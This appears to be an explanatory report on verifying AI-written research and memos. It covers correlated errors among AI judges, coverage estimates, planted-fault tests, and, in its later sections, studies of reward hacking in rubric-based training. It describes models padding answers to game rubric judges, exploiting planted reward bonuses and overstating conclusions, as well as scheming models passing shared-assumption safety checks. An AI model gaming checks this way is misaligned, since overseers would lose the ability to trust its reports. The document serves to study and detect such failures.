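Bowkis and colleagues develop this argument for AI safety research done by AI agents. The agents' work would feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make the risk look very small. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the real risk is much higher.

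A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before any research, that the model is scheming. Suppose also that a study never finds a problem in a safe model and misses the problem in a scheming model half the time.

- If the ten studies are independent, a scheming model passes all of them once in 1,024 times. Ten clean results cut the risk from 50% to about 0.1%.
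- Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study finds nothing wrong whatever the model is like. A scheming model then passes all ten about 10% of the time, and ten clean results leave a risk of about 9%.

The second risk is more than ninety times the first, although the ten results are identical. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because even a thousand would leave the risk at about 9%. A single study that didn't depend on the theory would help more.

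Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to suffer from this more than human research does. Copies of a model share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are ones people don't notice. The volume of work makes shared assumptions harder to trace, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. For example, two fair coin tosses give three facts: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

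People share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected them, and science usually recovers from bad judgment in this way. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety can rely on later correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. A town that closes a library runs a smaller version of the same risk if it sells the building.

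Their argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the remedies they discuss are partial. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how each probability depends on the others, makes known connections explicit but can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Choosing a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the result then depends on whoever chose them. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people could read carefully. These studies would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone.

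For an ordinary report, a checker can write down what each piece of evidence assumes and ask what support would remain if that assumption were wrong. For example, if three reports on library closures all measure use by counting loans, none of them can show what happened to people who came for the computers.

Leike is more hopeful about automated safety research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he expects it to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let safeguards improve along with them. He says Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code by the end of 2025. He accepts that fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research is worth doing, may become the bottleneck. He has also warned that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved", as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Carlsmith, writing a year before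 Bowkis and colleagues, thought people should try extremely hard to make automated safety research work despite the many ways it could fail.

Gradual progress would help with shared errors because people will still evaluate the most important results for some time. When they notice a recurring mistake, they can instruct the models to avoid it. Many of the small judgments in a research project also make little difference to its conclusion. But people can only correct mistakes they are able to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about the ones they can't. The hopeful view is strongest where an error shows up in a later result before it does much harm.

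### Judgments on which experts differ

Sometimes a reader rejects a memo even though a checker can find nothing wrong with it. Statement 7 of the library memo ranks longer hours above a library within walking distance. A councillor who represents elderly residents may know every fact in the memo and still disagree with that ranking.

Studies of expert judgment suggest that such disagreement is common. The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, but if each accepts about one paper in four, each would have rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The two annotators who scored claims for Singha Roy and colleagues had the same rubric and had helped to develop the method, yet gave different scores to 42% of the claims.

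Some of this disagreement is ordinary error. Reviewers get tired, miss things and set different thresholds, and a good check could catch some of that. Some also comes from differences in what reviewers value. One may prefer a risky new idea while another prefers a careful small result, and more facts won't necessarily make them agree. We can't tell from the percentages how much of the disagreement is of each kind.

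Anyone who tests a checking method against experts needs to know why the experts disagree. Suppose two experts choose between pairs of proposals and agree 77% of the time. If every pair has a right answer, and the experts are equally good and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect check would then disagree with each expert on about 13% of the pairs, and the test would count those disagreements as the check's errors. If the experts disagree because they value different things, the pairs they disagree on have no single right answer, and a check that passes one choice only reflects one set of values.

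Bowkis and colleagues point out that most proposals for supervising AI assume that one person can judge each part of a task correctly. They mention the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to compare and revise their opinions, as one improvement, though they don't expect it to be enough. It can at least help to separate disagreements over information from disagreements over values. If an expert changes her mind after learning what a colleague noticed, she probably disagreed because she lacked that information. If she understands the colleague's reasons and still disagrees, the two may have different values.

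When the disagreement is about values, a checker can help most by working out how much the decision depends on it. Suppose longer evening hours would benefit 300 people, and closing the branch would leave 120 people without a library within walking distance. If these are the only two effects, closing is the better choice unless the council thinks losing a nearby library matters more than 2.5 times as much to each person as gaining the evening hours. Discussing whether 2.5 is too high or too low is more useful than discussing whether the memo is "right", and it also shows which councillors would change their vote if the number of people affected turned out to be wrong.

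### A badly chosen question

The council asked whether to close the branch. A memo can answer that question well and still lead to a poor decision if the better question was how to spend 240,000 a year on library services. The town might open the branch on fewer days, move it into a school, or replace it with a mobile library. If the memo compares only closing the branch with keeping it as it is, checking its sentences for errors won't reveal that it left these options out.

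The form of a question can also distort the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that overstatement was more pronounced when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising and why. Such a question presupposes that one is more promising, and the agents dropped important qualifications to justify a choice. When asked for an overview of a topic, the agents also sometimes generalised from a single finding to the whole subject. The researchers observed these patterns while reading the reports and didn't test them by rewording the same question.

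A less visible error occurs when an answer measures something other than what people care about. Bowkis and colleagues treat deciding whether the two match as one of the hardest judgments in safety research. Researchers can't safely find out how a powerful model behaves when it has the chance to do serious harm, so they test its honesty in artificial situations and then have to decide what the results mean for real ones. The library memo similarly uses lending to measure whether readers were lost.

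Checking the finished memo can't fix a poor question, but a checker can ask for a second memo. The author gets the same documents and a more open question, such as how the town could best serve its readers with the money it has. If the new memo compares several alternatives and still recommends closing the branch, the council has a better reason to take the advice seriously. If closure drops to third place, the original recommendation depended a good deal on how the council phrased its question.

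## Estimating how much of one answer the checks cover

A memo can pass every check and still mislead, so the council will want to know how much of it the checks covered. A checker can easily produce a percentage, but that figure depends heavily on assumptions the council may never see.

### Auditing the library memo

The simplest estimate is the share of statements in which the checks could find a fault. In the memo, those are statements 1 to 6 out of eight, or 75%. A checker can question the author about statements 7 and 8, but that can't settle the value judgment in statement 7, and statement 8 depends on that judgment. This audit therefore treats both as uncovered.

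The checker can weight each statement by how much the recommendation depends on it. With the weights below, the six covered statements account for 65% of the total.

A check may also miss a fault in a statement that it covers. Its detection rate is the share of faults it catches, or 1 minus the share it falsely passes. Effective coverage takes this into account:

effective coverage = sum over all statements of (weight × detection rate)

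| Statement | Weight | Detection rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Visits fell 18% | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 2. The branch costs 240,000 a year | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 3. Lending held steady in a neighbouring town | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 4. Few readers would be lost | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 5. 70% chance that the main library absorbs the visits | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 6. The saving would pay for longer hours | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
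| 7. Longer hours matter more than walking distance | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Close the branch | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.465 |

The weights, rates and formula are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for memos of this kind. The 46.5% is the chance that the checks would catch a fault if the memo had exactly one, and if each statement's chance of containing it were proportional to the statement's weight. It is not the chance that the memo is right.

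Changing one assumption can change the result a lot. If critique catches only 20% of bad inferences instead of 50%, effective coverage falls to 42%. If a councillor raises the weight of statement 7 from 0.25 to 0.40 and reduces the other weights in proportion, effective coverage falls to 37.2%.

### Choosing the weights

*VetScore*, the system for checking veterinary answers, weights each claim by the harm it could cause if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The scale runs from 1, for details such as which statistical test a study used, to 5, for a drug dose. The system raises each score to the power 2.426, which gives a dose about 50 times the weight of a statistical detail. Suppose a passage contains four supported background claims that score 2 and one unsupported dose that scores 5. The supported share of the passage is then 80% by number of claims but only 30% by weight.

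Three annotators, all vets or veterinary students, rated each claim. They agreed only moderately on harm, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.62, on whether the sources supported a claim. People may therefore disagree more about the weights in a coverage figure than about the verdicts, so it makes sense to have two people choose the weights separately and to report both results.

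A claim's weight can also depend on the claims around it. Under the *VetScore* guidelines, a claim giving the highest dose tested in a study scores 1 when it appears alone. If another claim adds that no dose had adverse effects, the score rises to 4, because a vet could read the two together as a safety limit. Similarly, the claim in statement 3 that lending is steady matters little on its own, but it matters more once statement 4's prediction that few readers would be lost relies on it.

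Weighting improved the match with experts only when the score measured the total amount of unsupported harm. When it measured the supported fraction, an unweighted version did about as well. In the hand check of 120 splits, the researchers found faults in 9% but no omitted or invented claims. The list of claims therefore covered nearly everything in the answers. The researchers acknowledge that their score does not account for anything the answers left out.

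### Omissions and the denominator

The library memo doesn't mention free internet access, so that point adds no weight to the denominator. Effective coverage would be 46.5% whether the memo left out nothing important or the best argument against closure.

Coverage can rise when the memo gets worse. If the author deletes statement 7, the remaining weights add up to 0.75, and effective coverage rises to 0.465 ÷ 0.75, or 62%. The recommendation still depends on ranking longer hours above walking distance, but the author no longer says so. If the author instead adds the internet access as a ninth statement with a weight of 0.20, coverage falls to 39% until somebody checks that statement. A council comparing two memos by coverage could easily prefer the one whose author disclosed less.

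### Checks that miss the same faults

Suppose the council runs two critics on statement 4, and each misses half of the bad inferences. If the second critic is just as likely to catch the bad inferences that the first missed as any others, we can multiply the miss rates. Both critics would then miss only a quarter of the bad inferences, which would raise the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.75. If both miss exactly the same ones, the detection rate stays at 0.5.

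Most real cases lie between these extremes. If both checks have a miss rate *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the chance that both miss a fault is:

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives an idea of how large *r* can be. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better on 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, two critics that each miss half of the faults would both miss 39% of them. The detection rate for statement 4 would rise to 0.61, but the memo's effective coverage would rise only from 46.5% to about 48%. This is only a rough guide, because judging pairs of replies is a different task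 from finding faults in a memo.

A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

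Some of those shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Extra judges that make different mistakes are only useful if they are also reasonably accurate.

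Checks can also share a source. If the town budget gives an outdated cost for the branch, the citation check will pass it, a critic reading the same budget will accept it, and the author will probably repeat it when asked again. Multiplying the three checks' small miss rates would suggest that the error is almost certain to be caught, but all three miss it for the same reason. A recent invoice, or a phone call to whoever pays the bills, would help more than reading the budget a fourth time. If the overlap between checks is unknown, a cautious checker can give each statement the detection rate of its best single check.

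### How much of a real answer is checkable

The share of an answer that could be settled by evidence varies with the kind of writing. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced the VeriScore filter for checkable claims and counted 0.03 of them per sentence in stories, 0.92 in answers to ordinary user requests, and 2.24 in answers to questions about facts. *FactBench* (2024) sorts the parts of real answers by type and checks only facts and claims, leaving out instructions, questions and disclaimers. The share checked may therefore be calculated from much less than the full answer.

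The closest evidence on memos comes from *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings, and a program checked 77,272 claims against those filings.

| Verdict | Share of claims, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|
| Supported | 37–47% |
| Partly supported | 27–42% |
| Outside direct factual checking | 8–19% |
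| Checkable, but not resolved | 5–11% |
| Contradicted | 1.2–1.8% |

Depending on the agent, 76% to 83% of claims were either contradicted or at least partly supported. This is close to the library memo, where at least one check covers 75% of statements, but the investment memos were easier to check because their instructions banned ratings and price targets, which would have required the most judgment.

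A low error rate per claim still left 37% to 41% of memos with at least one contradicted claim. If a memo has *n* claims and each is contradicted independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one contradicted claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the agent running on GPT-5.5, with about 63 claims per memo and a rate of 1.8%, the formula predicts that 68% of memos would have one. The actual figure was 37% because the agent's errors clustered, with an average of three in each affected memo. For this reason, Luo and colleagues don't use the formula as a prediction.

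Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions the program had reported. But the paper has only placeholders, not figures, for how often the "supported" verdicts were wrong. A practitioner who read some of the memos noticed statements about events after the period the filings covered. The program tended to mark these as unresolved, even when a memo's whole outlook depended on one, so a small unresolved share can include the most important statement.

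Detection rates on soft answers can be much lower than the 0.9 assumed in the audit. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 checked medical answers about mental health and prenatal care against passages from a collection of 30 million. Clinicians had already marked the errors in these answers. The system caught 17% of the errors if only a "refuted" verdict counted as an alarm, and 45% if "no evidence" and "ambiguous" counted too. On SciFact, a set of short scientific claims, the figures were 81% and 97%.

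The wider definition caught more errors but would be tiring to use. The F1 scores for the medical answers imply that, under either definition, well over nine in ten alarms didn't match an error the clinicians had marked. Some of these alarms may still have been right, because the clinicians may have missed some errors.

If the library audit used 0.45 instead of 0.9 for statements 1, 2, 3 and 6, effective coverage would fall from 46.5% to 28.5%. With 0.17, it would fall to 17.3%. These lower values are probably too pessimistic for the first three statements, because the memo points to its sources, whereas the medical system had to find its own evidence. For a memo without sources, values closer to these would be appropriate.

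### Whether check scores match experts' overall ratings

High scores on the checks don't guarantee that an expert would prefer the answer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank computer science reports from several research systems by overall quality, then tested how often a model's scores favored the same report in a pair as the experts did.

| Model's score | Matches experts, all pairs | Matches experts, pairs where they agreed |
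|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores below | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Coverage of expected points | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

These figures are less bad than they look. Experts could declare a tie, so guessing would succeed less than half the time, and two experts agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs. The average of the scores did almost as well as a second expert. No single score came as close, which suggests that the scores capture different aspects of quality.

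The citation scores measured citations reasonably well. When experts and the model assessed the same claims, the model's judgments matched the experts' 69% of the time for citation recall and 75% for precision. The larger problem is that experts want different things from a report. One expert tended to prefer reports that covered the question well and kept to it, while another cared much more about whether the claims had support.

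The scores were also better at ranking systems than at ranking individual reports. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their agreement with experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. The figure for reports is the relevant one for a council with one memo. Different measures can also favour different systems. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Perplexity's research agent had more accurate citations than Google's, while Google's scored highest for comprehensiveness.

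### Measuring detection with planted faults

Checkers can plant known errors to measure detection rates instead of guessing them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with specialists who were checking long research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims the specialists received were hidden tests. These included four real sentences with an inserted error for every sound claim with a narrow scope and a clear source.

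The planted errors copied mistakes that research agents make at three stages of their work:

- **Collecting evidence:** citing the wrong source, or one that does not exist.
- **Analysing it:** reversing cause and effect, or merging separate facts into a misleading claim.
- **Generalising from it:** dropping a qualification, or extending a result to a field where nobody tested it.

The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to be paid in full, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since four in five of these claims were faulty, they caught between 51% and 76% of the faults, depending on how many sound claims they judged correctly. In later rounds they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents instead of working alone, and their accuracy reached 90.9% by the fourth round. A checker should therefore test the setup the council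 will use, including any help from a model.

For the library memo, the checker could take older council memos that people have already examined carefully and make copies with one fault each. One copy might have a changed figure, another might have a citation to a report that doesn't contain the claim, and a third might have "no readers were lost" in place of "lending did not fall". The checker can also delete an important consideration and see whether the critic asks about it. The checker also needs some unchanged copies, because a critic that objects to everything would catch every planted fault.

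Small tests leave a wide margin of error. If a check catches 14 of 20 planted faults, its measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be from 48% to 85%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Still, a measured rate with a known margin is better than the 0.9 in the audit, which had no basis. Running two checks on the same planted faults also shows how often both miss the same fault, so nobody has to assume the checks are independent.

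### Reporting a partial check

A report on a partial check should let the council see where it still has to use its own judgment. The checker can prepare one in five steps:

1. List every statement before checking starts, including those that no check can settle, and record any that a filter removes.
2. For each statement, name the person or model that checked it and the evidence they used. Note any checks that share a model or a source.
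3. Give the detection and false alarm rates from planted faults, with the number of tests, or write "unknown".
4. List the unchecked statements, and ask of each whether the recommendation would change if it were false. Put any that would change it at the top of the report.
5. Record who looked for missing considerations and where they looked.

For the library memo, the main part of the report might look like this (the results are invented):

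| Part of the memo | Checked by | Planted faults caught | Sound copies wrongly rejected | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 1–3 | A clerk, using the cited sources | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | No fault found |
| Statement 4 | A critic model; the clerk confirmed its objection | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Doubtful, because loans don't count people who visit without borrowing |
| Statement 5 | The same critic model, using follow-up questions | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Consistent, but the author gave no basis for 70% |
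| Statement 6 | The clerk, using costs the author supplied later | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | No fault found |
| Statement 7 | Nobody | – | – | The council has to decide |
| Statement 8 | Nobody separately | – | – | Depends on statements 4 and 7 |
| Omissions | A librarian at the branch | Unknown | Unknown | The branch has the area's only free internet access |

Above the table, the checker should write that nobody has checked statement 7, and that the case for closure fails if the council would rather keep a library within walking distance than have longer hours. The checker should also note the omission there, since it could change the decision. The 46.5% can go in a note below the table, with the weights and rates used to calculate it.

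## What happens when a model is trained to pass the checks

If a check produces a score, a model's developer can train the model to raise that score. A council that only uses the check on a memo doesn't change the model. A model trained on the score may learn to get past the check without writing better answers, and its answers may even get worse as its score rises. Researchers call this reward hacking. A detection rate measured on ordinary answers, like the planted-fault rates for the library memo, is therefore a poor guide to how well the check will work on a model trained to pass it.

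### Turning a rubric into a reward

For answers that rest on judgment, developers often build the score from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one question. Some criteria describe what the answer should contain, and others describe what it should avoid. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

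reward = (weights of wanted criteria met + weights of unwanted criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

During training, the model writes several answers to the same question (16 in the experiments). The training procedure then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest. The procedure repeats these steps for thousands of questions.

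Suppose a developer writes the following rubric for library memos and scores two of them:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, accurate memo | Padded memo with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the change in visits | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives the branch's annual cost | 2 | Met | Met |
| Describes what another town did | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions readers who can't travel | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions the effect on staff | 2 | Not met | Met |
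| Contains a false claim (unwanted) | 1 | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Score | | 7/11 | 10/11 |

The padded memo wins easily, even though its false claim might mislead the council. The false claim would need a weight above 4 for the accurate memo to win, or above 8 if the judge noticed only half of all false claims. The rubric also has no criterion about internet access, so training on it gives the model no reason to bring up the subject.

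HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, is a prominent example of this kind of scoring. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. HealthBench's own formula adds the weights of the wanted criteria that an answer meets, subtracts the weights of the unwanted criteria it meets, and divides the result by the total weight of the wanted criteria. Under this formula, the two library memos would score 6/10 and 9/10.

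Any such score depends on whether the judge applies the criteria as an expert would. Mahmoud and colleagues compared model judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts from a separate set of graded answers. Three leading models had macro-F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, which the researchers describe as within the range of agreement between human raters on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model from 2024, scored only slightly lower on this test, at 76.3.

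### When the judge gives credit it shouldn't

That small difference grew large in training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees more closely with leading models. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers by the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the choice of judge.

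Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316.

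The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds, which are easy to imagine with the library rubric:

- **Part of a criterion (36%).** The rubric asks for the branch's cost and its source, and the judge accepts the cost alone.
- **Something the answer never states (35%).** The rubric asks the memo to mention readers who can't travel, and the judge infers this from a remark about buses.
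- **The right topic but the wrong claim (29%).** The rubric asks what happened to lending in another town, and the judge accepts a general paragraph about closures.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A better judge therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. Splitting compound criteria, as claim splitting does with answers, might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, though this study didn't test it.

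Grading every stage of training with a panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning. They had the model being trained write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks for unprompted. In the runs with the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weaker judge's own score gave no sign of this peak.

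### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers with those of the original model. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric show where the trained model got worse:

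| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. This imbalance is hard to prevent, because an expert can list ten facts that a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer might be misleading. After training, the model met more of the criteria for including something (42.5% of their weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

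HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and things to avoid. On its questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The researchers acknowledge that this fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. They ran each training configuration only once, and no doctor compared the answers. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it probably widened the gap.

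These results make claims of success harder to interpret. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small research agent with rubric rewards, including rewards for individual searches that turned up useful evidence. The agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 37.6 for the untrained model with the same tools and 60.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. But three of the four benchmarks also score reports against rubrics, so although the agent may well write much better reports, those scores can't show whether it also picked up habits that the rubrics fail to penalise.

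### Requiring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. A model can then miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. After such training, a model told "My baby has a fever" replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

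The proposed remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the library rubric, a developer could group the first three criteria with the ban on false claims, for a total weight of 7, and put the other two in a second group with a weight of 4. The accurate memo still scores 7/11. The padded memo fails the first group because of its false claim, so its score drops from 10/11 to 4/11. But the result depends on the grouping. An accurate memo that missed one criterion in each group would score 0, even if it met the other three.

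The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
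| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training a model on the sum of its scores on the criteria improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Making answers shorter hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrote each group and cancelled its credit if, for example, the answer delayed urgent care. It did no better than the much simpler method of asking the judge for a single score on the whole list.

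Every version that used the rubric as a reward made the model's answers less appropriate than they were before training. Training the model to imitate example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the full method, but lowered its results on a science exam. A developer who has good example answers should at least try imitation before using a rubric as a reward.

The damage also depends on the subject. Adding up criteria lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and general dialogue but raised it in creative and other writing. The result can also depend on the judge. In science, two models compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric, and one chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs while the other chose it in 90%. Judging without a rubric is therefore no more definitive than judging with one, and it would be worth having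 people read some of the answers on which the judges disagree.

The same study includes a test that a developer can run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points under the summed rubric, while deleting the most important advice removed only 0.9. For the library rubric, a developer could delete the memo's main argument and see whether the score falls. If the score hardly changes, training will barely reward the model for arguing well.

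### Dropping and changing criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of the rubric each time it calculates the reward. Within a step, it scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, because otherwise a difference in scores might reflect the criteria instead of the answers.

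They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly grade the answers. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. With no criteria dropped, its medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from Sonnet late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best in most tests. In medicine, dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

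Dropout barely changed the best scores reached during training, which were about the same with and without it in medicine and only slightly higher with it in science. It mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with more than 21 without it. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little from dropout, but finding that point takes a better judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

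Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. They also tried the opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, and got worse results than with no remedy.

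The stronger judge in these tests also graded by rubrics, so the results show that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but not whether it helps with qualities that no criterion mentions.

Adding criteria during training is a more direct way to deal with omissions. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers as training goes on and turns the differences into new criteria. It improved scores on general benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over training with fixed rubrics written by people. That gain doesn't measure how much hacking the new criteria prevented.

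The developers of the research agent DR Tulu went further, adding negative rules to penalise each new form of reward hacking that appeared in training, according to a survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). But Singha Roy and colleagues found that more than half of DR Tulu's main conclusions were materially overstated. The agent may not have learned to overstate from its reward, but the rules evidently didn't prevent it. The survey also describes StitchCUDA, a system for writing code, which pairs the rubric with a test that runs the program. For an answer that rests on judgment, a developer could instead pair the rubric with a check of the citations or the arithmetic. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts, and a developer could combine that approach with any of these methods.

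### Spotting reward hacking in training transcripts

No rubric will anticipate every trick, so it helps to notice when a model has found one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tricks can be detected from training transcripts. They built weaknesses into the reward by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for itself. They measured quality by the ordinary rubric score, without the bonus.

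Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the run that rewarded self-praise on medical questions, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

The researchers then gave an AI agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from each of the six runs, but not the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that the model may have learned, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began. It found the hacking in all six runs. The hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and the agent's estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps across the runs. General coding agents also found the hacking in every run, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, each missed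 it in three runs.

Comparing answers over time reveals the problem, because a confident summary at the top of a memo looks normal until every memo starts that way. This comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm, since all six runs contained hacking. Each run also had only one planted weakness.

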